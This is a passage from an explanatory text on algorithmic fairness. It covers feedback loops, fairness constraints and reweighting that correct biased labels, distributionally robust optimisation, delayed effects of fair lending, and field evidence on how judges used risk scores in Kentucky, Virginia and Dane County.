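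No single employer can easily end this. An employer that hired people with unclear results from the second group would find a third of them untrained, and its policy alone would hardly change workers' incentives. If all employers ignored group membership, 82 percent of unclear results would come from trained workers, so employers would hire everyone with an unclear result. Training would then be worth $8,000 in both groups, and the difference between them would disappear. This result depends on the numbers in the example and on employers having no other feature that reveals the group. Coate and Loury also found that affirmative action could correct employers' beliefs, but that in some cases employers would lower their standard for the disadvantaged group so far that its members had less reason to train.

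### Arrest and later risk scores

Criminal justice could contain a similar loop if arrest changes a person in ways that risk tools measure. *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, a press release from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, describes a study by the epidemiologist Seth Prins that followed 500 boys from Pittsburgh public schools from age 7 to 28. In each round of the study, interviewers asked about their attitudes to stealing, fighting and selling drugs, how often they had done such things, and how many of their friends had. Many risk questionnaires cover the same topics. After each arrest or conviction, antisocial attitudes and behaviour increased, as did the number of friends who broke the law.

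Boys already heading for trouble might have been arrested more and changed more. Prins therefore adjusted for school performance, mental health, parents and neighbourhood, and in some models for any unmeasured trait that stays constant over time. These adjustments cannot rule out every other explanation. For example, a new group of friends could have led to both the arrest and the change in attitudes.

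If arrest itself makes a boy more likely to offend, a boy arrested in a heavily policed district will later get a higher score than one who behaved the same way elsewhere but was not arrested, and the higher score may be a correct forecast. This differs from label bias, where only the record is wrong. The study did not test the other half of the loop, in which higher scores lead courts to treat people in ways that produce further arrests.

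### Predictions that become labels

In the loops described so far, a model affects the world and officials then record what happened. Sometimes the prediction itself becomes the record, as when a lender labels the applicants its model rejected "bad risks" and trains the next model on those labels. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) uses the term "model-induced distribution shift" for changes that earlier models cause in the data for later ones. The term covers performative prediction, the departure of users whom a model serves badly, and model collapse, in which generative models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer kinds of case.

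Small errors can accumulate quickly when labels come from earlier models. Suppose 30 percent of a group qualify for a loan, each later model learns from the previous one's output, and every model misses 5 percent of the people its training labels mark as qualified. After ten models, only 18 percent of the group are labeled qualified, although nobody's circumstances have changed. Each model reproduces 95 percent of the positive labels it learned from, so a developer who checks only the latest one will find few errors.

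Wyllie and colleagues trained such sequences on several datasets, including photographs of faces. Accuracy and fairness could get worse within a few generations, even when the original data were unbiased. In one experiment on celebrity photographs, which combined model collapse with labels from earlier classifiers, accuracy fell by 15 percent and the minority group disappeared from the data. The harm was smaller when the researchers chose training batches that represented every combination of group and label.

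These experiments are more extreme than most public uses of prediction. A court's labels come from arrests, which a risk score can influence but does not produce. The nearest equivalents are records in which an official's classification replaces an outcome that nobody observed, as when a bank lists a refused applicant as a likely defaulter. A bank can limit the damage by marking which labels are predictions and keeping a separate set of observed outcomes.

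## Changing the training objective to correct for injustice

Separating predictions from observed outcomes stops new errors from building up, but it leaves the errors that officials have already recorded. A developer who cannot collect better data can still change what the training algorithm minimises. Several such corrections come with proofs, each of which assumes that the injustice affected the data in a particular way.

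### A fairness constraint that corrects the labels

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past trainees from each of two groups. In both groups, half the trainees had strong application files and half had weak ones, and 80 percent of those with strong files and 20 percent of those with weak files actually succeeded. Managers recorded the first group's results correctly but recorded half of the second group's successes as failures.

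| | First group, recorded successes | Second group, true successes | Second group, recorded successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 strong files | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| 500 weak files | 100 | 100 | 50 |

With the simple loss, ERM accepts a kind of applicant only if more than half of their recorded results are successes. It therefore accepts applicants with strong files from the first group but nobody from the second, where applicants with strong files have a recorded success rate of 40 percent.

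Now suppose the employer requires equal opportunity, so the rule must accept the same share of recorded successes in each group. The ERM rule is not allowed, because it accepts 80 percent of them in the first group and none in the second. The employer could accept nobody, or accept all strong files, which would include 400 of the first group's 500 recorded successes and 200 of the second group's 250, or 80 percent in each.

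| Rule | Errors against the records | Errors against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Strong files from the first group only (plain ERM) | 450 | 700 |
| Strong files from both groups | 550 | 400 |
| Nobody | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the rules that satisfy the constraint, accepting strong files from both groups makes the fewest errors against the records, so constrained ERM selects it. This is also the best rule for the true outcomes. The employer can find it without knowing how many results the managers misrecorded or which group they wronged.

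Blum and Stangl (2019) prove the general result in *Recovering from Biased Data*. The result requires that the managers misrecorded successes at random. The successes still recorded for the second group are then a representative sample of its real successes, so the records give the correct share of successes that a rule accepts, even though they undercount the total. The theorem lets the employer use a different rule for each group because the features that mark a strong file may differ between groups. If those features were the same, the employer could learn the rule from the first group's accurate records alone.

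### When the constraint works

Blum and Stangl also allow people from the disadvantaged group to be missing from the data. Let r be that group's share of the population and e the error rate of the best possible rule, which is 20 percent in the example. Let s and f be the shares of the group's successes and failures that remain in the data, and v the share of the remaining successes recorded as failures. Constrained ERM finds the best rule if

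(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)s(1 − 2v) − ef] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)f − es(1 − 2v)] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than accepting nobody, and the second ensures that it makes fewer than accepting everybody. In the example, r and v are one half and nobody is missing, so the two expressions equal 0.2 and 0.7. The first expression falls to zero if managers misrecord 75 percent of the second group's successes. Compared with accepting nobody, accepting strong files from both groups then avoids 300 errors in the first group but adds 300 recorded errors in the second. With any more misrecording, the employer accepts nobody under the constraint.

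The constraint works better when the wronged group is small, because the larger group's accurate records then make up more of the data. If the second group made up a quarter of the trainees, the employer would find the right rule as long as managers recorded any of that group's successes correctly.

Other criteria are less reliable. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, which rules out the correct rule. That rule accepts 20 percent of the first group's recorded failures but 40 percent of the second group's, because some people recorded as failures in the second group actually succeeded. Demographic parity, which Blum and Stangl also reject, would work in this example because mislabelling does not change the number of strong files. It fails when successful people are missing from one group's files, because the correct rule then accepts a smaller share of the people who remain.

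The theorem also assumes that the two groups have the same true success rate and that the best rule has the same error rate in both. Blum and Stangl consider these assumptions realistic for some offences that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The assumptions do not hold together for the lender with sound records. If the lender approves everyone with steady work, it approves 84 percent of the people on the Hill who would repay and 46 percent of the people in the Flats who would. To equalise these shares, it would have to refuse some people with steady work or approve some who have a 25 percent chance of default. There may be good reasons to do that, but it would not correct an error in the data.

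Even where the success rates are equal, the misrecording may not be random. Suppose managers misrecorded half of the second group's successes among strong files, but none among weak files. The second group's recorded successes would be 200 strong files and 100 weak ones, and the correct rule would accept 67 percent of them, compared with 80 percent in the first group. Equalising these shares with the least added error means turning away a sixth of the first group's strong applicants, who did nothing to cause the problem.

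### Extending the theorem

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and derive similar conditions for demographic parity. They also relax the assumption that everyone with a strong file has the same chance of success. The result still holds if everyone with a strong file has at least an 80 percent chance and everyone with a weak file has at most a 20 percent chance, provided the groups' overall success rates are equal.

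Real applicants seldom divide so neatly. For data with any distribution, Sharma and Deshpande consider a rule that may abstain, for example by passing everyone with a 20 to 80 percent chance of success to a human. If the best such rule satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides on, constrained training on the biased data produces the right decision for all of them, under the same two conditions. But a rule that abstains this often may leave most decisions to the human, who may be one of the managers who misrecorded the results.

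Developers usually restrict the candidate rules, for example to simple formulas. Sharma and Deshpande prove a version of the guarantee for any set of candidates, but it requires the best candidate to remain best when the probabilities change slightly, and it tolerates less bias. In one of their examples, where the disadvantaged group is a fifth of the population and nobody is missing from the data, the guarantee holds when up to 25 percent of that group's successes are misrecorded.

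They also study bias that enters the data repeatedly. If each manager who handles a trainee's file misrecords a fifth of the second group's remaining successes, the constraint in the example still works after six managers, when 26 percent of the successes are still recorded correctly, but fails after the seventh, when 21 percent are. Sharma and Deshpande warn that such simple models cannot faithfully represent historical and cultural bias.

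### Does fairness cost accuracy?

The constraint raises the error rate measured against the employer's records from 22.5 percent (450 of 2,000) to 27.5 percent, but it lowers the error rate measured against the true outcomes from 35 to 20 percent. Developers who report a trade-off between fairness and accuracy normally measure accuracy against the recorded labels, and here that means the rule scores higher when it repeats the managers' errors.

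In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan criticize researchers for citing label bias as a reason to build fair models and then ignoring it when they evaluate them. They varied the amount of bias in a controlled way, accounted for it in the evaluation, and found that fairness can often improve accuracy. They also proposed a training method that uses unlabelled data. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected that the method assumes these data are fair, and that all the experiments in the submitted version used synthetic data. The reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with its execution.

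Synthetic data are hard to avoid in this research, because a developer who had the true labels for real people would train on them. The experiments therefore show that the trade-off can disappear, but they don't show how often it does.

More recent work calculates the trade-off for a given distribution. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) draws on a known result that the most accurate rule under a constraint such as equal opportunity uses a different threshold for each group. In the employer's case, thresholds of 50 percent for the first group and 35 percent for the second would accept the strong files in both. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives the best rules when a constraint covers several features at once, such as race and sex. In both papers, the rules are best for the distribution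 that the developer supplies. If the labels in that distribution are biased, the calculated loss of accuracy from the fairness constraint is a loss of agreement with the records.

### Reweighting the labels

The employer could give the second group's recorded successes more weight in training instead of constraining the rule. In the example, counting each of them three times turns 200 successes and 300 failures among strong files into 600 successes and 300 failures, so ERM accepts strong files. Weak files then have 150 successes and 450 failures, so ERM still rejects them. Blum and Stangl derive the factor of three by comparing the two groups' recorded success rates, a method that assumes the true rates are equal.

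The comparison can fail when two biases cancel out. Blum and Stangl describe a case in which a quarter of each group succeeds and the features predict success perfectly. Suppose the second group has 800 people, of whom 200 succeed. Managers record 100 of the successes as failures, and 400 of the 600 true failures are missing from the records. The records then show 100 successes among 400 people, which is the correct rate, so the employer applies no correction. But the people with strong files appear as 100 successes and 100 failures, so accepting them does not reduce the training error that ERM minimizes. ERM with an equal opportunity constraint would still find the right rule if the second group were small enough.

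Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from a different model of the injustice. They suppose that the true labels satisfy some fairness criterion, and that a biased official kept as close to the truth as possible while departing from that criterion by a certain amount. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It follows that

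true P(y|x) is proportional to recorded P(y|x) × exp(λ·c(x, y))

where c expresses the fairness criterion and λ the strength of the bias. The developer can therefore correct the bias by weighting the cases, without changing any label. Jiang and Nachum see this as a legal advantage, because training on altered labels might count as using falsified data.

For demographic parity, the algorithm works as follows:

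1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.
3. If a group's rate is too low, give more weight to its positive labels and less to its negative ones.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the rates match.

In the employer's data, this amounts to multiplying the second group's odds of success by a single factor. A factor of about 3.7 raises the group's average from 25 to 50 percent, the estimate for strong files from 40 to 71 percent, and the estimate for weak files from 10 to 29 percent. The employer would then make the right decisions, but the estimates would still differ from the true probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, because managers who misrecord successes at random do not make the kind of error Jiang and Nachum assume.

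To test the method against true labels, Jiang and Nachum took a standard set of images of handwritten digits and relabelled a random 20 percent of the training images as 2. They then trained classifiers to predict 2 about 10 percent of the time, its true frequency.

| Training | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.2% |
| Adjusting the finished model's outputs | 89.8% |
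| Adding the constraint to the training objective | 94.1% |
| Reweighting | 96.2% |
| True labels | 97.9% |

The result is impressive, but the researchers knew how often the label 2 should occur, and few institutions know the equivalent figure for people. On the COMPAS data, reweighting for demographic parity cut the largest gap in prediction rates from 0.20 to 0.02 but raised the error rate, measured against re-arrests, from 31.5 to 35.4 percent.

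Adriaensen and colleagues instead have the user describe the bias. Such a description is an assumption too, but it is easier to see and dispute than the assumption that the truth satisfies a fairness criterion.

### When only the mix of groups changes

A learned rule may also do badly on a group because the training data contain too few of its members, even if every label is correct. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) examines this case. Under subpopulation shift, the groups' shares of the population differ between training and use, but any given rule's average loss within each group stays the same.

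Suppose 90 percent of the training cases come from a majority group. Plain ERM produces a model that errs on 10 percent of the majority and 30 percent of the minority. A model constrained to have equal error rates errs on 15 percent of both. If the population has the same mix as the training data, the ERM model errs on 12 percent of people overall, so the constraint increases the overall error rate. If the majority makes up only 60 percent of the people on whom the developer uses the model, the ERM model errs on 18 percent, so the constraint reduces the overall error rate.

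Maity and colleagues prove that the constraint raises the overall error if the majority's share in use is at least

(R_0 − F_0) / (R_0 − R_1)

and lowers it otherwise. R_1 and R_0 are the majority's and minority's error rates under plain ERM, and F_0 is the minority's rate under the constraint. In the example the turning point is (30 − 15)/(30 − 10), or 75 percent.

This criterion concerns total errors. If a population has the same mix of groups as the training data, a developer may still prefer the constrained model because it halves the minority's error rate, but cannot justify that choice as an improvement in overall accuracy.

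They also show when a constraint exactly recovers the best rule for the new population. That rule must satisfy the constraint, and the shift must be of a kind that the constraint can correct for. The first condition is not enough on its own, and they construct a case in which it holds but enforcing fairness still makes the model worse. For a constraint that equalises loss among people with the same label, such as equalised odds, the second condition holds if the overall base rate stays the same. A group can then be arbitrarily rare in the training data, provided the developer has enough cases overall.

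They tested this on the COMPAS data, with four groups defined by sex and by whether defendants were white. On a test set with equal numbers from each group, the constrained model was correct for 65.2 percent of defendants and the ordinary model for 63.4 percent. On a test set with the original mix of groups, the ordinary model was slightly more accurate, at 66.8 percent compared with 66.0 percent. The researchers created the balanced test set by resampling the same file, so they knew that only the mix had changed. The theorem does not apply when the relation between features and outcomes also changes, as it did between the Chicago cohorts.

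### How average loss can drive a minority away

The mix of groups can also change because of the model itself. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider services such as speech recognition that developers retrain on data from current users. A minority with an unusual accent contributes little to the average loss, so ERM can leave the group's error high. Some of its members then stop using the service and supplying data, so the group contributes even less to the loss when the next model is trained. Hashimoto and colleagues call the minority's high error *representation disparity* and its growth over time *disparity amplification*.

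In their model, each group k changes from one round of training to the next according to

users in next round = current users × share who stay + new users

where the share who stay falls as the group's average loss rises.

In one of their examples, a service has a single setting, θ. One group wants it at −1 and the other at 1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want. If the groups are equally large, ERM sets θ to 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. Suppose the share of users who stay is exp(−loss), which is 37 percent here, and equal numbers of new users join each group. The groups stay equal only if nothing disturbs them. If one becomes slightly larger, θ moves towards the setting it wants, more of its members stay, and the imbalance grows by about 10 percent in each round. Eventually the service suits only one group, even though the groups started out equal and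 nobody intended to favour either.

### Minimising the worst-case loss

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average loss on the training distribution with the highest average loss on any distribution close to it. If P is the training distribution, the robust risk is

R_dro(θ; r) = the largest E_Q[loss] over all distributions Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r

Here D is the chi-squared divergence, the average over P of (Q/P − 1)². One can think of an opponent who reweights the training cases to make the model's loss as high as possible, while keeping D at most r. The developer chooses the model with the lowest loss after this reweighting.

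This protects groups that the developer cannot identify, which matters because online services often do not know their users' race or accent. If a group makes up a share a of the data, an opponent with a budget r of (1/a − 1)² can shift all the weight onto it. The group's average loss therefore cannot exceed the robust risk. A developer who wants to protect every group that makes up at least 20 percent of users sets r to 16.

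In practice, the developer chooses a cut-off c and minimises the average of

(loss − c)² for cases with a loss above c, and 0 for the rest

Cases with a loss below a cut-off, which the model already handles well, add nothing to the training objective, and the cases with the highest loss add the most. With a cut-off of 0.5, a case with a loss of 1.5 counts a hundred times as much as one with a loss of 0.6.

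Hashimoto and colleagues also show that no group will ever fall below a minimum share of users if every group starts above that share and makes up more than that share of new users, and if the robust risk stays low enough in every round. They acknowledge that the condition on risk is hard to verify because it depends on how readily users leave.

They first tested the method on a simulated task with two groups of equal size. One rule was accurate for both groups, but the best rule for either group was no better than a coin toss for the other. In most runs with ERM, accuracy for whichever group had become the minority collapsed after about 300 rounds. It stayed at about 80 percent with DRO.

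The second test used an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues trained ERM and DRO versions on 366,361 tweets, with the share in African-American English set at 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 percent. They paid 1,000 people to each retype ten tweets with one of the ten systems, rate it from 1 to 5, and say whether they would keep using it. They used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. DRO raised the median satisfaction of minority users from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70 to 85 percent, with only a slight loss for the majority.

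The researchers used real ratings but simulated the departures. They also assigned participants to a dialect by giving them tweets to copy, so the participants may not have spoken it. The test shows that robust training can improve a product for a neglected kind of text, but it is weaker evidence of how real communities of users would grow or shrink.

### Known groups and noisy labels

If the developer knows who belongs to which group, DRO can consider only mixtures of those groups and needs no general limit on how far the data can shift. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes this method, group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss of any group. The guarantee covers every possible mix of the groups, so the developer does not have to predict how the mix will change. In the example with 90 percent from the majority, group DRO would select the model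 that errs on 15 percent of both groups over the one that errs on 10 percent of the majority and 30 percent of the minority. Considering only mixtures of real groups also avoids a common fault of DRO, which is that protecting against implausible distributions can worsen results on likely ones.

Group DRO has trouble with large neural networks, which can fit nearly every training case in every group. The worst group's training loss is then low, but its loss on new cases can still be high. The same paper finds that the gap remains large unless developers apply strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit the training data.

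Noisy labels are a more serious problem for records of injustice. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that if one group's labels are much noisier than the others', group DRO will either overfit the noise or fail to equalise the losses. Group DRO can also reproduce the errors of the employer's managers by giving the most weight to the group they wronged. In the employer's data, the second group's recorded error rate is 25 percent if the employer accepts none of its members and 35 percent if it accepts those with strong files. Group DRO minimises the worst group's recorded error, so it accepts no one from the second group.

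DRO without known groups has a similar weakness. It gives extra weight to cases with high losses, but a loss may be high because the label is wrong. The worst-off cases may also not correspond to any group that has suffered discrimination. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. It suits tasks such as speech recognition, where the labels are mostly right and the main injustice is neglect.

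### Fair lending rules that lower credit scores

A rule can satisfy a fairness criterion on correct labels and still harm the people the criterion is meant to protect. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study how a bank's loans affect borrowers' credit scores, which rise if they repay and fall if they default.

Suppose repayment raises a score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above 67 percent. The bank gains $100 from a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, so it makes a profit on average only if the chance is above 80 percent. Its customers come from two groups:

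| Chance of repayment | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 200 | 8,000 |
| 70 percent | 300 | 2,000 |
| 10 percent | 500 | 0 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends to everyone with a 90 percent chance of repaying, which is 20 percent of the smaller group and 80 percent of the larger. If it has to lend to the same share of each group, it will lend to 80 percent of both, because bad loans to 300 people in the smaller group cost it less than refusing thousands of profitable customers in the larger one. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of those who would repay in each group, which is 84 percent in the larger group.

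| Lending rule | Loans to the smaller group | Average change in the smaller group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 200 | +7.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 469 | +8.3 |
| Equal approval rates | 800 | −17.0 |
| Best for the group's scores | 500 | +8.5 |

Equal approval rates give the smaller group four times as many loans as maximizing profit would, and leave it with lower credit scores than if the bank had lent it nothing. The harm is most likely when the protected group is small, because the bank would then lose the most profit by lending less to everyone else. This reverses Blum and Stangl's result, in which a small group benefits most from the larger group's influence.

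Liu and colleagues prove that either criterion can raise or lower the protected group's scores, depending on how the scores are distributed. Equal opportunity does better in this example, but they find settings where it does worse. It can lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it were maximising profit, if there is a lot of inequality within that group. In their model, maximising profit never lowers a group's average score, provided any loan the bank expects to profit from is also expected to help the borrower. This condition is plausible when a default costs the lender the whole loan and a repayment earns it only the interest.

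A constraint that increases lending is more likely to help if the bank underestimates the protected group's scores, because the bank then lends the group too little without the constraint. So the case for a constraint depends on whether the low scores are wrong, as in the employer's records, or correctly predict who will default.

The model covers one round of lending and assumes that the scores of people the bank refuses do not change. It therefore leaves out what they lose when they cannot buy a car or start a business. Including that loss would make generous lending look better, though a default can also do more damage than lowering a borrower's credit score.

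As an alternative, Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the protected group's improvement while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. Here the bank would lend to the 500 people with at least a 70 percent chance of repaying, giving up $15,000 in expected profit, compared with $120,000 under equal approval rates. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, a training method with a similar aim. The user defines what counts as an unfair long-term effect and sets a tolerance, such as 5 percent, and ELF keeps the probability of returning a model with such an effect below that tolerance.

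Both proposals need information about how decisions change people's lives, which a bank lacks for the kinds of applicant it has always refused.

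## What happened when courts and agencies used risk scores

Better data and a better training objective can improve a risk tool's scores, but the tool's effect also depends on how people use them. In most courts a judge can ignore the score. Laws also attach consequences to it, such as a recommendation for release or, in Louisiana, the loss of any chance of parole.

Suppose a tool recommends release for 600 of 1,000 defendants. Judges would have released 500 of those 600 anyway, and they release 40 of the other 100 because of the recommendation. They also jail 40 people they would otherwise have released, because they take the lack of a recommendation as a warning. The tool has changed 80 decisions but not the number of people in jail, and nobody could have predicted this from its AUC.

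Risk scores should be compared with the decisions judges make without them, which are often hurried. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that bail hearings last two to five minutes. According to *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, most bail judges have no training for the task and must decide on the spot with limited information. Even a mediocre tool could therefore improve these decisions, if judges used it.

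### Kentucky's bail law

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges had to give a reason for deciding otherwise. The economist Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases.

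Judges changed the way they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, presumably because some of the people who no longer had to pay would have paid and gone home anyway. That increase faded over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and arrests before trial both rose. The simulation of New York bail decisions had suggested much better results.

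The law introduced a default along with the score, so comparing Kentucky before and after 2011 cannot separate their effects. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright isolated the effect of the default by comparing cases with and without a lenient recommendation. In borderline cases, the recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 percent more likely. For example, if judges would have granted lenient bail to 30 of every 100 such defendants without the recommendation, they granted it to about 40 with it. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed even where the prediction had not.

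Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official recommendation was to release. A legislature could therefore change bail decisions by moving the line between moderate and high risk, without making the tool more accurate.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia adopted a risk tool to free up prison beds for violent offenders, whose sentences had been lengthened by a 1994 reform. The state hoped to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences on their chance of a new felony conviction within three years. If the score fell below a cut-off, the cover sheet given to the judge had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

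Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. They compared changes in outcomes between defendants the risk assessment tool covered and those it did not, among about 65,000 people sentenced between July 2000 and June 2004.

The tool did influence judges. According to Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper, people who narrowly missed a recommendation for diversion were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people who narrowly received one, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. But judges followed only 44 percent of the recommendations for diversion. They also seem to have treated a missing recommendation as a reason to be severe, so longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers.

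Age accounts for much of the disagreement between judges and the tool. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only 9. But judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert someone under 23 than an older person with the same score and the same recommended sentence. The judges may have known that young people reoffend more, and shown leniency because they considered them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier research, including the New York simulation, may have mistaken such choices for prediction errors.

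They also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. The table combines their estimates with figures from Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023). In the second column, nobody with a low score goes to jail or prison. In the third, low scorers for whom the guidelines recommend prison get a year in jail instead.

| Change in the chance of incarceration (percentage points) | What happened | No incarceration for low scorers | A year in jail instead of prison |
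|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants the tool covered | No detectable change | −19 | −7 |
| Under 23, relative to older defendants | +4 | +12 | +8 |
| Black, relative to white defendants | No detectable change | +3 (uncertain) | 0 |

Judges' discretion therefore prevented most of the reduction in incarceration that Virginia had wanted, but it also protected young defendants from much of the tool's effect. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much youth should count in a defendant's favour, which cannot be determined from any measure of accuracy.

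Following the tool's recommendations would not have made it good at preventing crime, either. Its AUC was only 0.579, and a more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built with many more features reached 0.591. This was partly because everyone the tool scored had committed similar low-level offences, which made them hard to tell apart.

A second Virginia tool, for people convicted of sex offences, could only lengthen the sentences that the guidelines allowed. Yet after courts adopted it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became about 24 percent shorter. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gave them a second opinion to cite if someone they had treated leniently offended again. This fits Albright's account of recommendations as protection from blame, though interviews cannot establish that this protection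 caused the declines.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for everyone at once, so researchers had to estimate what would have happened without the changes. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided that problem by randomising whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the score. With or without the score, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

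The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go without depositing money. A formula combined the PSA's three scores with local policy to recommend one or the other. The percentages below come from the counts reported by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
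|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge and PSA agreed | 70% | 76% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often, but left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged. It also did not improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count an error when the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who would not. The share of cases with an error was the same with and without the PSA.

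The PSA alone would probably have done worse than the judge. For missed court dates and for new violent crime, its recommendations had a significantly higher error rate than the judge's decisions, mainly because it recommended cash bail for many people who did not need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

This comparison depends on treating both errors as equally bad. Suppose the PSA recommends cash bail for 100 more people than the judge does, and 20 of them would commit a crime on a signature bond. The PSA then demands bail needlessly from 80 more people and avoids 20 missed crimes, a net increase of 60 errors. A court that thought a missed crime was five times as bad as a needless demand would prefer the PSA. The result therefore partly reflects how strict the local recommendations were, and the underlying scores might rank people reasonably well.

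The trial is strong evidence, but only about one courtroom. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that a single judge handled all the cases in the original study, which used assignments made between 2017 and 2019. Another judge might have relied more on the score or made worse decisions without it.

Later work looks at what happens when the same people return to court. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) explains why this is hard to study. People re-enter the trial only if police arrest them again, and the score may have affected whether that happens by influencing the judge's first decision. If the score led judges to keep some risky people in jail, for example, fewer of them would return in the half of the trial that used it, and the two groups of returning defendants would no longer be alike. Earlier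 analyses avoided the problem by using only first arrests.

*Triage Score* (2026) describes a related trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. The researchers had everything the judges had seen. This removes another difficulty, which is that events in court, such as a relative's appearance, can influence a decision without being recorded in the data.

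### Do overrides help?

A judge who overrides a tool may have information that the tool didn't use, such as a defendant's new job or a witness's description of a threat. The judge may also be acting on prejudice or reacting to a shocking detail that has little to do with risk.

Suppose a judge releases 50 people whom the algorithm would jail, and jails 50 whom it would release. These overrides reduce crime only if the 50 released offend less often than the 50 jailed would have. Nobody can observe what the jailed people would have done if released, so *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops methods to estimate it from real bail decisions.

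Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The study found suggestive evidence that they did better because they made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

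These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge made fewer errors than the PSA. Perhaps that judge was one of the skilled minority. The PSA also recommended cash bail much more often than the judge required it, so some of its extra errors came from strictness. An average over judges would be a poor guide to policy, because banning overrides would lose the contribution of the best judges, while encouraging overrides would mostly lead to worse decisions.

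The evidence from Virginia on the same point is weaker. After accounting for the official risk score and the recommended sentence, Stevenson and Doleac found that their alternative score did not help predict which defendants judges would divert. This gives no sign that the judges had spotted risks the official tool missed. But the alternative score also came from the files, so it could not show what judges had learned from seeing the defendant in court.

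Public pressure does not seem to make judges better at choosing when to override algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing a competitive election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct rates changed little.

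### Screening reports of child abuse

The most encouraging result comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) randomised whether workers could see an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Access to the tool reduced the number of children who later went to hospital with injuries and narrowed racial disparities.

Injuries treated in hospital are a better outcome for this purpose than most of those in an agency's own files, because caseworkers do not decide whether a child is injured. If the researchers had counted later removals from home, a tool that made caseworkers more suspicious could have appeared to find more danger by causing more removals. The measure still misses neglect and injuries for which nobody seeks treatment.

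The child protection workers were also deciding where to send help and attention, whereas a bail judge mostly decides whom to restrain. A false alarm can still frighten a family and put it under surveillance, but an investigator can discover the mistake on the first visit. A person wrongly jailed before trial has no comparable way to prove that they would have stayed out of trouble.

Human workers made every decision in both groups, so the experiment does not show that an agency should let the algorithm decide. In some child welfare offices, workers may have reduced racial disparities and improved accuracy by overriding the algorithm.

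### Racial disparities with and without a tool

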